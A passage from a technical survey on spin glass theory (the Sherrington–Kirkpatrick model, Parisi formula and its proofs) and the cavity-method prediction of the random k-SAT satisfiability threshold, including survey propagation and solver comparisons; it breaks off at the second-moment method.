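### Negative entropy

The ensemble prediction requires only the number q. Over the random draw of the couplings, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼmⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is Gaussian with variance q, so q must satisfy

q = E[tanh²(β√q g)],

where g is a standard Gaussian variable. The corresponding estimate of the free energy density is

F_RS(β) = log 2 + E[log cosh(β√q g)] + (β²/4)(1 − q)².

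Sherrington and Kirkpatrick derived this replica symmetric formula with the replica method. For β up to 1, the only solution is q = 0, and the estimate is log 2 + β²/4, which equals the annealed rate and is correct. Above β = 1, there is also a positive solution. The annealed rate must fail when β is large enough, because it grows like β² while log Z grows only linearly in β.

Now let β go to infinity. The quantity tanh²(β√q g) is close to 1 unless g lies within about 1/β of zero, so 1 − q falls like √(2/π)/β. Substituting this into the formula gives

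F_RS(β) ≈ β√(2/π) − 1/(2π).

The coefficient of β is the estimated maximum of H/n, and the constant is the estimated entropy per spin, which is 1/n times the logarithm of the number of configurations that attain the maximum. The estimated ground-state energy is −0.798 per spin, about 4.5% off the correct value of −0.763. The estimated entropy is −0.159 per spin. For 100 spins, this would mean that about a ten-millionth of a configuration attains the maximum, but at least two must, because flipping every spin leaves H unchanged.

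Sherrington and Kirkpatrick noticed the negative entropy themselves. *Low energy excitations of vector spin glasses* (2023) reports that their simulations also disagreed with the formula in the same temperature range.

### The de Almeida–Thouless test

A more sensitive test, which Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless published in 1978, asks whether the replica symmetric solution is stable. In terms of messages, suppose that the field on spin i changes by a small amount ε. Its mean changes by ε(1 − mᵢ²), and the field on each other spin j changes by βAᵢⱼ times this amount. The couplings have random signs, so the relevant quantity is the sum of the squared changes, which is ε²β²(1 − mᵢ²)². On average, each step away from the original spin therefore multiplies the squared disturbance by

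α = β² E[sech⁴(β√q g)].

Disturbances die out if α is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, in which case the covariances left out of the calculation are no longer negligible. The condition α < 1 resembles the one for the magnet on a three-neighbour graph, where 2 tanh(b) had to stay below 1.

For β up to 1, α equals β². For every β above 1, the positive solution has α greater than 1, so the replica symmetric solution fails as soon as β exceeds 1. At low temperature, α grows like 0.53β. The failure can't be detected from the sign of the entropy near β = 1, where the entropy is still positive, at about log 2 − 1/4 ≈ 0.44.

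An external field h adds h to the arguments of tanh, cosh and sech in these formulas. A strong enough field holds the spins in place and brings α back below 1. Fabio Toninelli proved in 2002 that replica symmetry fails wherever α exceeds 1. Lopatto (2026), in *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved the converse, that the replica symmetric formula is exact wherever α is at most 1, so the test is correct everywhere for the SK model.

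In other models, however, a solution can pass this test and still be wrong. Mourrat and Schertzer (2026), in *On the local nature of the de Almeida-Thouless line*, add to the SK model an interaction of adjustable strength among groups of p spins, with p at least 3. At q = 0 the test still gives α = β², however strong the new interaction is. Yet for any β below 1, a strong enough interaction breaks replica symmetry. The test examines only small changes to the replica symmetric solution, and in these models the better solution is far from it.

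### Clusters within clusters

The overlap of two configurations, R = (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢσᵢ′, is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Assuming that covariances between spins are negligible is equivalent to assuming that two configurations drawn from the same instance nearly always have the same overlap, q. (At zero field, this holds only up to flipping all the spins in a configuration, which changes the sign of R.) The assumption fails if the configurations form several clusters, because two configurations from the same cluster resemble each other more than two from different clusters. The spins are then correlated, as in the magnet at strong coupling. *The cavity method for quantum disordered systems* (2010) explains that correlations within each cluster are small, so the cavity method still applies there.

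Clusters can't simply be averaged with equal weight, because adding a spin changes their relative weights. Suppose that a new spin feels the field x, including the factor β, in a certain cluster. Adding it multiplies the cluster's weight by X = 2cosh(x), and clusters with a strong field gain on the others. For one level of clusters, the method assumes that the number of clusters whose log weight is within y of the largest grows like exp(my), for some m between 0 and 1. If the factors X are independent across clusters, multiplying every weight by its own factor reproduces the same pattern, only with all weights rescaled. The effect on log Z is

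(1/m) log E[Xᵐ]. (independence presumed, conditional on the cluster)

The quantity (1/m) log E[X^m] equals the annealed average log E[X] at m = 1 and approaches the quenched average E[log X] as m goes to 0. The parameter m is also the probability that two random draws fall into different clusters.

Giorgio Parisi's proposal, first published in 1979 in the language of replicas, repeats this construction. Each cluster splits into smaller clusters, those split again, and the number of levels goes to infinity. Adding levels makes the estimate more accurate. Two levels lower the estimated maximum of H/n from 0.7979 to 0.7636, according to the figures in *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ~0.76 SK-model ground state free energy* (2025). Montanari quotes a numerical value of 0.76317 for the limit.

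The entropy remains a useful check on intermediate levels. In a related one-level calculation, *Quenched complexity of marginal states in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass* (2026) still finds a small negative entropy and takes this as a sign that more levels are needed. With infinitely many levels, the entropy is positive at every positive temperature, and *Analysis of the infinity-replica symmetry breaking solution of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* notes that it must vanish like T² as the temperature T goes to zero.

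### The Parisi formula

With infinitely many levels, a probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 takes the place of the single number q. At zero external field, the limit F(β) of (1/n) log Z is the smallest value, over all such distributions μ, of

log 2 + u(0, 0) − (β²/2) ∫ s μ([0, s]) ds, with s running from 0 to 1.

Here s is a value of the overlap, and μ([0, s]) is the probability that μ gives to values of at most s. The function u(s, x) depends on μ and solves

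∂u/∂s = −(β²/2) (∂²u/∂x² + μ([0, s]) (∂u/∂x)²), with u(1, x) = log cosh x.

The variable x is the cavity field on a single spin. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, describes u(s, x) as the effective contribution of that spin to the free energy when its field is x at level s of the tree of clusters. One starts at s = 1, where the field has its final value, and works back to s = 0, averaging at each level over the field's remaining randomness. Between two values s and t where μ([0, s]) has a constant value m, the equation reduces to the average from the last subsection:

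u(s, x) = (1/m) log E[exp(m u(t, x + β√(t − s) g))].

Physicists call the distribution μ the order parameter. It is the distribution of the overlap between two configurations drawn independently from the same instance, up to sign when there is no external field. A distribution concentrated at one point q describes a system without clusters, and for it the formula reduces to F_RS. Since the true value is a minimum over all distributions, the replica symmetric estimate can be too high but never too low.

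### The proof

The physicist Francesco Guerra took the first step with Toninelli in 2002, proving that (1/n) log Z has a limit. They interpolated continuously between a system of n spins and two separate systems of n₁ and n₂ spins, where n₁ + n₂ = n, and controlled the sign of the derivative. Gamarnik (2026) recounts in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* that the expected optimum of the large system is therefore at least the sum of the expected optima of the small ones, and a standard lemma about such sequences then gives the limit.

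Guerra used the same technique to compare the SK model with the cavity prediction. The replica symmetric case is short enough to follow. Give each spin its own independent Gaussian field √q gᵢ, and for t between 0 and 1 let

Hₜ(σ) = √t H(σ) + √(1 − t) Σᵢ √q gᵢσᵢ.

At t = 0 the spins are independent, and at t = 1 the system is the SK model. Let φ(t) be the expected value of (1/n) log Z for Hₜ. Integration by parts for Gaussian variables gives

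φ′(t) = (β²/4) ((1 − q)² − E[(R − q)²]),

where R is the overlap of two configurations drawn from the system at t. The starting value φ(0) is log 2 + E[log cosh(β√q g)]. Adding the integral of (β²/4)(1 − q)² gives exactly F_RS. The remaining term is never positive, so the replica symmetric formula is an upper bound for every n and every q. The identity also measures the error of the independence assumption: it is β²/4 times the mean squared deviation of the overlap from q, averaged over the interpolation.

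In 2003 Guerra replaced the single Gaussian field with a hierarchy of fields, arranged according to μ. The discarded term again has a definite sign, so every choice of μ gives an upper bound on the free energy. The best of these bounds is Parisi's value. Michel Talagrand proved in 2006 that the discarded terms vanish in the limit for the best μ, which makes the bound exact. The proof required excluding overlaps other than those allowed under μ, which he did by applying interpolation bounds to pairs of configurations with a prescribed overlap.

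Neither argument explains why the clusters should form a tree. Dmitry Panchenko later derived the tree from the Ghirlanda–Guerra identities, a set of relations among overlaps that the SK model satisfies after a perturbation too small to change the free energy. The identities describe the overlap between the first of k configurations drawn from one instance and a new configuration drawn from the same instance. With probability 1/k, this overlap is independent of all the previous overlaps. Otherwise it equals one of the k − 1 overlaps between the first configuration and the others, each with probability 1/k. Panchenko proved that overlaps with this property are ultrametric, which means that among any three configurations the two smallest overlaps are equal. Equivalently, the configurations are the leaves of a tree. Ultrametricity gives another proof of the lower bound when combined with a cavity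 argument by Michael Aizenman, Robert Sims and Shannon Starr, which compares systems of slightly different sizes. Panchenko used this approach to extend the formula to a wider class of models.

These proofs establish the formula without justifying its original derivation. In the replica method, the average of Zᵏ depends on a k × k table of overlaps. Parisi guessed a hierarchical form for this table and then let k go to 0, where such a table has no meaning. Gamarnik writes that the method still lacks rigorous justification, even though proofs have confirmed many of its values. Montanari and Sen (2022), in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, regard the cavity method as closer to a probabilistic argument because it is in effect an induction on n, but it rests on the same strong assumptions about the structure of the configurations. A proof for one model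 therefore does not justify using either method on another. Guerra's bound, in particular, requires the discarded term to have a definite sign, and in some spin glass models it does not.

### Full replica symmetry breaking

Parisi predicted that the optimal μ has infinitely many levels, but the Parisi formula alone does not rule out a μ concentrated on a few points. *The SK model is infinite step replica symmetry breaking at zero temperature* (2017) proved that no finite number of levels is enough at zero temperature. *Existence of Full Replica Symmetry Breaking for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (2025) proved a continuous hierarchy just below the critical temperature, and in July 2026 Lopatto extended this to every temperature below it (β > 1). At zero field, μ has a smooth density with no gaps on an interval from 0 to q*, and a point mass at q*. This mass is the probability that two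 draws land in the same smallest cluster, and Lopatto shows that it is always more than 41%. Lopatto proved in *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (2026) that with an external field the interval begins above 0 and μ has a point mass at each end.

Zero temperature needed a separate argument. *FRSB in the SK spin glass* (Chen, 2026) presents a proof, written by ChatGPT 5.6, that the hierarchy then covers every overlap from 0 to 1, so for any value in this range some pairs of near-optimal configurations have about that overlap. Chen also shows that 1 − q*, which measures how much two configurations in the same smallest cluster differ, lies between 1/β² and 2/β². The replica symmetric solution had put 1 − q at about 0.8/β, which greatly overestimates this difference at low temperature.

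The repaired solution is only just stable. The de Almeida–Thouless number α, recomputed with the correct distribution of fields inside the smallest clusters, equals exactly 1 at every temperature below the critical one. Lopatto proved that the corresponding condition holds with equality at every level of the hierarchy, a property physicists had called marginal stability.

### Finding near-optimal configurations

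Parisi's formula gives the maximum of H/n, 0.763, but not a configuration that attains it. Simple algorithms fall well short of this value. *From Maximum Cut to Maximum Independent Set* (2024) lists 0.532 for a greedy rule and 0.637 for rounding the solution of a convex relaxation. Simulated annealing reached about 0.758 in the paper's experiments.

In 2019 Montanari devised an algorithm based on AMP that gets within any chosen fraction ε of the optimum, provided that μ has no gaps. The algorithm follows one branch of the tree of clusters. It starts at the origin, the centre of all the near-optimal configurations, and takes many small steps, each at right angles to its current position, until it is close to a vector of ±1 entries. The equation for u determines how far each coordinate moves. Without gaps, the tree branches at every level, so a small step can always reach the next level of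 clusters. Small steps could not cross a gap in this way, because the tree does not branch there. For fixed ε, the running time is C(ε)n², which is proportional to the size of the input.

For seven years this guarantee depended on an unproved assumption, which Montanari still described as a belief in his February 2026 survey. Lopatto's theorem of July 2026 proves the assumption at every temperature below the critical one, and Chen's result does the same for a later version of the algorithm that works directly at zero temperature. Finding a nearly optimal configuration of the SK model is therefore a solved problem, although choosing the best signs for an arbitrary matrix is NP-hard even to approximate.

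The value 0.763 also applies outside the SK model. Montanari and Sen describe a theorem on splitting the vertices of a random graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. When the average number of neighbours d is large, the best split cuts about d/4 + 0.763√(d/4) edges per vertex. At d = 100 this is 28.8, compared with 25 for a random split.

Proving an upper bound for a given matrix is much harder. The standard convex relaxation guarantees only that H/n is at most about 1, and Montanari reports that relaxations of the same family that require far more computation do no better on SK matrices. There is also evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better. Afonso Bandeira, Dmitriy Kunisky and Alexander Wein constructed random matrices for which the maximum is close to 1, but which a broad class of powerful algorithms cannot distinguish from SK matrices. Parisi's value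 is right for almost every matrix drawn from the SK distribution, but it would be almost a quarter too low for one of these constructed matrices.

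## How the satisfiability threshold of random k-SAT was predicted

A random k-SAT formula has n Boolean variables and m clauses. Each clause contains k different variables chosen uniformly at random, each negated independently with probability 1/2. The clause density is r = m/n. Large formulas almost always have a solution at low density and almost never at high density. *The asymptotic k-SAT threshold* (2013) credits Friedgut with proving that this change is sharp for every k ≥ 3. Physicists wanted to know the density at which it happens. For k = 3, simulations put it near 4.26, while approximate replica calculations had given 4.48 and 4.40. The cavity method gave a more precise answer in 2002, after a simpler version of the same calculation had failed badly.

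### The expected number of solutions

A fixed assignment violates a random clause with probability 2⁻ᵏ, because only one of the 2ᵏ patterns of negations makes every literal false. The clauses are independent, so the expected number of solutions is

E[Z] = 2ⁿ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ.

For k = 3 this number shrinks to zero once r exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, so almost no formula above that density has a solution. But 5.19 overestimates the threshold by more than 20%.

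The error comes from averaging over formulas. At r = 5 and n = 1,000 the expected number of solutions is about 10¹¹, although almost no formula of that density has any. The rare formulas that do have solutions have enormous numbers of them, because one solution usually brings others with it. A variable can change its value freely unless some clause depends on it, meaning that all the other literals in the clause are false. Given that an assignment satisfies the formula, a clause containing the variable depends on it with probability 1/(2ᵏ − 1). The number of such clauses is approximately Poisson with mean kr/(2ᵏ − 1), so the variable is free with probability

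q = exp(−kr/(2ᵏ − 1)).

For k = 3 and r = 5 clauses per variable, the probability that a variable in a solution can be flipped without violating any clause is about 0.12. A solution with 1,000 variables then has, on average, more than 100 other solutions that differ from it in just one variable.

A simple correction is to count only the solutions in which no false variable can become true. Every satisfiable formula has at least one, since we can start from any solution and keep switching false variables to true until no further switch is possible. A true variable contributes a factor 1 to this count and a false one a factor 1 − q, which gives

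(2 − q)ⁿ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ. (independence presumed)

For k = 3 the estimated threshold falls to 4.67. Most of the remaining error comes from solutions that differ in many variables, which this count still treats as separate.

### Belief propagation on a formula

BP avoids the average over formulas by estimating log Z for a typical formula or a given one. Let w(a→i) be the estimated probability that every variable in clause a other than i takes the value that does not satisfy a. Clause a then gives weight 1 to the value of i that satisfies it and weight 1 − w(a→i) to the value that does not.

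To compute w(a→i), take another variable j of the clause and look at the other clauses in which j appears. Some of them are satisfied by the same value of j as a, and the rest by the opposite value. Let Aⱼ be the product of 1 − w(b→j) over the clauses b that agree with a in this way, and Bⱼ the same product over those that disagree. If j violates a, it also fails to satisfy the clauses that agree with a, so this value has weight Aⱼ. The value that satisfies a has weight Bⱼ. Hence

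w(a→i) = ∏ⱼ Aⱼ/(Aⱼ + Bⱼ), (independence presumed)

where j runs over the variables of a other than i. In the two-clause formula from the first section, x₁ and x₂ appear nowhere else, so each factor is 1/2 and w = 1/4. The weights 1 and 3/4 give x₃ the message (4/7, 3/7) found there.

Mézard and Zecchina, in *The random K-satisfiability problem*, worked out the replica symmetric threshold for k = 3 with the min-sum version of BP, which here looks for the smallest number of violated clauses. Its messages reduce to warnings. A clause sends a warning to a variable when each of its other variables receives more warnings against satisfying the clause than for it. Let w now be the probability that a random edge carries a warning. A variable receives a Poisson number of warnings for each of its two values, with mean 3rw/2. If p is the probability that the two numbers are equal, then

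w = ((1 − p)/2)². (independence presumed)

The solution w = 0 always exists and has no warnings or violated clauses. At higher densities there is also a solution with warnings, and once r reaches 5.18 it predicts that every assignment violates a positive fraction of the clauses. The replica symmetric threshold is therefore 5.18, barely below the first-moment value and well above 4.67.

### Clustering and condensation

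The replica symmetric assumption fails because the solutions split into clusters before they disappear. In *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems*, Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues located the changes in cluster structure by counting clusters by size. Suppose about exp(nC(s)) clusters contain exp(ns) solutions each, where the function C is called the complexity. These clusters together contain about exp(n(s + C(s))) solutions, so most solutions belong to clusters whose s maximises s + C(s), subject to C(s) ≥ 0. At an interior maximum, the slope of C is −1.

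For k = 4 the calculation gives three transitions:

- At r = 9.38, the clustering transition, most solutions become divided among exponentially many clusters. Below this density small clusters may exist, but nearly all solutions lie in a single large one.
- At r = 9.547, the condensation transition, the complexity of the typical clusters reaches zero. Above this density a few of the largest clusters contain most of the solutions.
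- At r = 9.93 the last clusters disappear and formulas become unsatisfiable.

For k = 3, clustering and condensation coincide at a density of about 3.86, so a few large clusters contain most of the solutions as soon as clusters appear. *Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability* (2008) also reports that clusters still contain many solutions just below the satisfiability threshold, so the typical number of solutions does not shrink gradually to one as the density approaches the threshold.

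Krzakala and colleagues also describe the first two transitions in terms of correlations. Above the clustering density, the values that a random solution gives to all variables beyond some distance from variable i carry information about i, however large the distance. But a fixed number of randomly chosen variables remain nearly independent up to condensation. BP combines only a few messages at a time, so Krzakala and colleagues argued that it should keep working after clustering and fail after condensation.

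They tested this on 4-SAT with a procedure called decimation. It runs BP for 20 iterations, picks the variable with the most lopsided estimated distribution, draws a value for it from that distribution, simplifies the formula and repeats these steps on the simplified formula. About 40% of runs ended in a solution at r = 9.5, between clustering and condensation, but the procedure failed at r = 9.7, above condensation.

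Above the condensation threshold, the relative sizes of the largest clusters follow the pattern assumed in the one-level calculation for the SK model. This pattern is called one-step replica symmetry breaking (1RSB), and its parameter m falls from 1 at the condensation threshold to 0 at the satisfiability threshold.

### From messages to surveys

The threshold is the point where the last cluster of solutions disappears, whatever its size. The 1RSB calculation can weight each cluster by its number of solutions raised to a power m. With m = 1 it weights all solutions equally, and the averages of its messages satisfy the BP equations. To find the threshold, we set m = 0, which weights all clusters equally and also makes the equations much simpler.

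Within a cluster, some variables are frozen, meaning they have the same value in every solution. Clause a sends a warning to variable i when all its other variables are frozen at values that do not satisfy it, so that i has to. Since warnings can vary between clusters, the survey η(a→i) is defined as the fraction of clusters in which a sends a warning to i.

Mézard and Zecchina derived equations for the surveys in 2002, and Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina, in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method*, gave a simpler derivation. Define Aⱼ and Bⱼ as before, with surveys in place of the BP messages. If warnings from different clauses are independent across clusters, Aⱼ is the probability that j receives no warning to satisfy a, and Bⱼ the probability that it receives none to violate a. There are four cases:

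| Warnings received by j | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | AⱼBⱼ |
| only to violate a | Aⱼ(1 − Bⱼ) |
| only to satisfy a | (1 − Aⱼ)Bⱼ |
| both | (1 − Aⱼ)(1 − Bⱼ) |

The last case is a contradiction and can't occur in a cluster of solutions. Excluding it leaves a total probability of Aⱼ + Bⱼ − AⱼBⱼ. Clause a warns i only if every other variable is in the second case, so

η(a→i) = ∏ⱼ Aⱼ(1 − Bⱼ)/(Aⱼ + Bⱼ − AⱼBⱼ). (independence presumed, conditional on the cluster)

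These are the survey propagation equations, which differ from BP in allowing a variable to be free within a cluster. A variable that appears in no other clause has Aⱼ = Bⱼ = 1. Under BP it violates a with probability 1/2, whereas under survey propagation nothing forces it to violate a. The survey propagation equations are themselves BP equations for variables that can be true, false or free.

The Bethe formula for this three-valued system estimates the number of clusters instead of the number of solutions. With C now denoting the complexity of all clusters that have frozen variables,

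nC = Σ log Qₐ − Σ (dⱼ − 1) log Vⱼ,

where the first sum runs over clauses, the second over variables, and dⱼ is the number of clauses containing j. Vⱼ is the probability that the warnings reaching j do not contradict each other. Qₐ is the probability that the other clauses send no contradictory warnings to the variables of a and do not force all of them to violate it:

Qₐ = ∏ⱼ(Aⱼ + Bⱼ − AⱼBⱼ) − ∏ⱼAⱼ(1 − Bⱼ),

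with j now running over all k variables of a. If every survey is zero, then every Qₐ and Vⱼ is 1 and C = 0, as it should be when there is only one cluster and it has no frozen variables.

A prediction for random formulas requires a distribution of surveys that the update leaves unchanged. For a variable j in clause a, the numbers of other clauses in which j has the same sign as in a and the opposite sign are independent Poisson variables, each with mean kr/2. Mertens and colleagues found the distribution numerically with a pool of up to a million samples. For k = 3, all the surveys go to zero below r = 3.927. At that density a second solution appears with C above zero, and C then decreases as r grows. The predicted satisfiability threshold is the density at which C reaches zero. Beyond it, the expected number of clusters in a typical formula would be less than one.

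For k = 3, the predicted threshold is r = 4.26675, with an error of about 0.00015 from the finite pool and running time. The first published value was 4.256. Mézard and Zecchina traced the difference to a poor random number generator. The generator's quality matters because a single run can use more than 10¹⁴ random numbers.

### Predicted thresholds and the large-k expansion

The table compares the first-moment estimate with the clustering and condensation densities from Krzakala and colleagues, and with the satisfiability thresholds from Mertens and colleagues. The last column gives the density above which the 1RSB solution passes their stability tests.

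| k | First moment | Clustering | Condensation | Satisfiability | Stable above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 5.19 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.267 | 4.15 |
| 4 | 10.74 | 9.38 | 9.547 | 9.931 | 9.08 |
| 5 | 21.83 | 19.16 | 20.80 | 21.117 | 17.8 |
| 6 | 44.01 | 36.53 | 43.08 | 43.37 | 33.6 |
| 7 | 88.38 | – | – | 87.79 | 62.5 |

The first-moment estimate is 22% too high at k = 3 but less than 1% too high at k = 7. For large k, Mertens and colleagues expanded the equations in powers of 2⁻ᵏ and found a threshold of

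2ᵏ ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2,

plus terms that vanish as k grows. Mathematicians later proved that the cavity prediction is correct for all sufficiently large k.

The simple count from the start of the section explains the constant. The first-moment threshold is 2ᵏ ln 2 − (ln 2)/2 to this order, and near it a variable is free with probability q of about 2⁻ᵏ. Counting one solution per group replaces 2ⁿ by (2 − q)ⁿ, which lowers the growth rate of the count by q/2. One extra clause per variable lowers that rate by about 2⁻ᵏ, so the correction lowers the threshold by 1/2. When k is large, most of the 1RSB correction to the first-moment threshold therefore comes from single free variables.

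The condensation density follows from a similar argument. A typical cluster has about qn free variables, so it contains about 2^(qn) solutions. Dividing the expected number of solutions by this size lowers the threshold by ln 2 instead of 1/2, to 2ᵏ ln 2 − (3/2) ln 2. Krzakala and colleagues obtain the same value from the full equations. For large k, this is only about 0.19 clauses per variable below the satisfiability threshold. Clustering begins at a much lower density, close to (2ᵏ/k) ln k.

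At k = 3 the higher-order terms are too large to ignore. The displayed formula gives a threshold of 4.70 and an expansion to seventh order gives 4.307, while solving the survey equations numerically gives 4.267.

### Checks on the prediction

The 1RSB calculation assumes independence within each cluster, so it would fail if the clusters split into smaller ones or gathered into groups. Mertens and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They first changed one survey slightly and followed the squared change through the graph, much as the de Almeida–Thouless test does for the SK model. Each step reaches k(k − 1)r further surveys on average, or about 26 at the 3-SAT threshold, so the squared change must shrink by more than this factor at each step for the total to die out. It does at every density up to the predicted threshold.

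In the second test they added or removed a single warning in a small fraction of clusters and calculated whether these changes multiply. For k = 3 they multiply below r = 4.15 and die out above it, and for k = 4 the boundary is 9.08. The 1RSB solution is therefore unreliable below these densities, but it passes both tests at the satisfiability threshold for every k from 3 to 7.

This is good but not conclusive evidence for the predicted values. Like the de Almeida–Thouless test, both tests examine only small departures from the assumed solution, so they can miss a better one far away. Describing typical solutions of 3-SAT may also require more levels of clusters. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that one-step breaking is not enough for k = 3 and that full replica symmetry breaking is probably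 necessary. But the threshold depends on the count that weights all clusters equally, and the tests succeed for that count near 4.267.

A large simulation has nevertheless challenged the cavity value for k = 3. Lundow and Markström (2017), in *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, estimated the density at which half of all formulas are satisfiable, using a complete solver and up to four million formulas per density. This density falls from 4.2897 at n = 100 to 4.2661 at n = 200, slightly below the cavity value, and to 4.2618 at n = 325. If it does not rise at larger n, the threshold is at most 4.262.

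The disputed difference is about 0.1% of the threshold, and the simulated formulas are too small to resolve it. In the simulations, the range of densities over which satisfiability disappears narrows like n^(−0.625), but a theorem rules out any rate faster than n^(−1/2) for large n. Lundow and Markström conclude that their sizes have not reached the asymptotic regime. They also show that small formulas can be misleading for 2-SAT, where the threshold is known to be 1 but a smooth curve through data up to n = 250 extrapolates to 1.15. Their argument assumes that the half-satisfiable density decreases steadily as n grows, which nobody has proved for k-SAT. For k = 4, their estimates stay above the cavity value at every size, but the largest size is only n = 125.

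### Survey propagation on a single formula

The survey equations can also be run on a single formula instead of averaging over random formulas. Mézard and Zecchina did this in 2002 for a 3-SAT formula with 10,000 variables and 42,000 clauses, a density of 4.2. The surveys converged, and the estimated number of clusters of solutions was about e³⁴. They also used the calculation to predict where a local search that never accepts an increase in violated clauses would get stuck. They expected the most numerous clusters of local minima to violate about 44 clauses, and in repeated runs the search stopped at about 48.

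Mézard and Zecchina then compared the surveys with 1,000 solutions found by WalkSAT, a randomised local search that repeatedly changes variables in violated clauses. For each variable, the surveys give the fractions of clusters in which it is frozen true and frozen false. The difference between these fractions agreed closely with the variable's average value in the WalkSAT solutions. They took this as a sign that WalkSAT samples solutions uniformly. The later discovery of condensation makes this doubtful, because at this density a uniform sample should come mostly from a few large clusters, while the surveys weight all clusters equally.

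To find a solution, one combines survey propagation with decimation:

1. Start from random surveys and update them until they stop changing.
2. For each variable, estimate the fraction of clusters in which it is frozen true, frozen false or free.
3. Fix the variable with the strongest bias to its more common frozen value.
4. Remove the clauses that this satisfies, delete the variable from the others, and return to step 1.
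5. When all surveys have fallen to zero, pass the remaining formula to WalkSAT.

Fixing a strongly biased variable eliminates few clusters. Fixing a balanced variable, which is frozen true in about half the clusters and false in the other half, is much riskier. In a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,200 clauses, fixing one such variable almost exactly halved the estimated number of clusters. Once all surveys are zero, the remaining variables are no longer frozen, and an ordinary local search can usually find values for them that satisfy the remaining clauses.

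The procedure can fail if the surveys do not converge or if the fixed values lead to a contradiction. *A backtracking survey propagation algorithm for K-satisfiability* puts the procedure's limit for 3-SAT at a density of about 4.252, just below the predicted threshold of 4.267, based on runs with about a million variables. Between these two densities, decimation drives the estimated complexity below zero. Below 4.252, fixing many variables at once can make the running time nearly linear in n. Lundow and Markström cite proofs that decimation with either BP or survey propagation fails before the threshold, contrary to early hopes that survey propagation would work all the way up to it.

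### Comparison with other solvers

In March 2026, Skenderi and colleagues compared survey propagation on k-SAT with two local searches and two graph neural networks, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT. Like survey propagation, these networks pass messages along the edges of the factor graph, but their update rule is learned from training formulas rather than derived from an independence assumption. QuerySAT also proposes trial assignments as it runs and receives feedback on how well they satisfy the clauses.

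The training sets contained 168,000 formulas for 3-SAT and 84,000 for 4-SAT, with 16 to 256 variables and densities on both sides of the threshold. The networks did best when trained to reduce clause violations directly, but NeuroSAT did much worse when trained to reproduce solutions from a conventional solver. During testing, Skenderi and colleagues increased the number of message-passing rounds in proportion to n, because a small fixed number gave poor results.

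The local searches were simulated annealing and focused Metropolis search. Focused Metropolis search picks a random violated clause and a random variable in it, and proposes changing that variable. It always accepts a change that reduces the number of violated clauses. For 3-SAT, it accepts a change that adds one violated clause with probability 0.37, one that adds two with probability 0.37², and so on.

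On test formulas with up to 256 variables, focused Metropolis search solved 99.98% of the satisfiable 3-SAT formulas and 95.15% of the 4-SAT ones. Simulated annealing solved 98.75% and 82.61%, QuerySAT 92.38% and 66.57%, and NeuroSAT 84.48% and 47.52%. These figures may be slightly too high for all the solvers, because a formula counted as satisfiable only if at least one of them found a solution. Survey propagation did poorly at these sizes, where short loops are common, and improved on larger formulas.

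The next table therefore shows the estimated density up to which each solver works on very large formulas. The times are averages for formulas with 1,024 variables, at density 4.1 for 3-SAT and 9.4 for 4-SAT.

| Solver | Density limit, k = 3 | Density limit, k = 4 | Seconds, k = 3 | Seconds, k = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Focused Metropolis search | 4.2 | 9.8 | 1.83 | 3.80 |
| Survey propagation with decimation | 4.2 | 9.7 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
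| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 | 1.82 | 13.04 |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 | 134.43 | 322.53 |
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | at most 8.1 | 14.57 | 24.91 |

The density limits are rough because the test formulas were spaced 0.1 apart in density. On 3-SAT, QuerySAT reaches a density close to that of the classical methods, but takes about 50 times as long as survey propagation. The gap in density is much wider on 4-SAT, where both networks fail before the clustering transition at 9.38. Survey propagation still works past the condensation transition at 9.547, and focused Metropolis search reaches a slightly higher density, even though it doesn't estimate the clusters.

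Results for colouring random graphs are similar. With five colours, the predicted threshold is an average of 13.669 neighbours per vertex. Focused Metropolis search works up to about 13.0 and BP with decimation beyond 12.4, while the better of the two networks reaches at most 11.4. With three colours and up to 256 vertices, that network solved 92.49% of the colourable instances and simulated annealing solved 90.25%. Earlier studies had tested networks mostly on 3-SAT and three-colouring, where the differences between solvers are smallest.

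## What has been proved about the satisfiability threshold

The statement that random 3-SAT has its threshold at 4.267 combines three claims. The first is that the transition is sharp, meaning that the probability of a solution drops from near 1 to near 0 over a range of densities that shrinks as n grows. The second is that the location of this drop converges to a fixed density, and the third is that this density equals the 1RSB value. Mathematicians have known since 1999 that the transition is sharp for every k, and since 2026 that its location converges for every k ≥ 3. They have proved the 1RSB value only for large k.

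Ehud Friedgut proved that the satisfiability threshold is sharp. For each k there is a sequence of densities r₁, r₂, … such that, for any fixed ε > 0, large random formulas with n variables almost always have a solution at densities below rₙ − ε and almost never have one above rₙ + ε. The theorem does not give the values of rₙ or show that they converge. For 3-SAT, rₙ could, as far as the theorem shows, keep moving between 4.2 and 4.3 as n grows. For k = 2, Václav Chvátal and Bruce Reed had already shown in 1992 that the threshold is exactly 1.

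One can still prove bounds on rₙ without knowing that it converges. The expected number of solutions gives an upper bound of about 2ᵏ ln 2. Early lower bounds came from analysing algorithms that find solutions. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014) report in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* that the best of these is of order 2ᵏ(ln k)/k, which is too low by a factor that grows with k. Better lower bounds needed a way to prove that solutions exist without finding any.

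### The second-moment method

The second-moment method tests whether a few exceptional formulas supply most of the expected number of solutions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the number of solutions Z satisfies

P(Z > 0) ≥ (E[Z])² / E[Z²].

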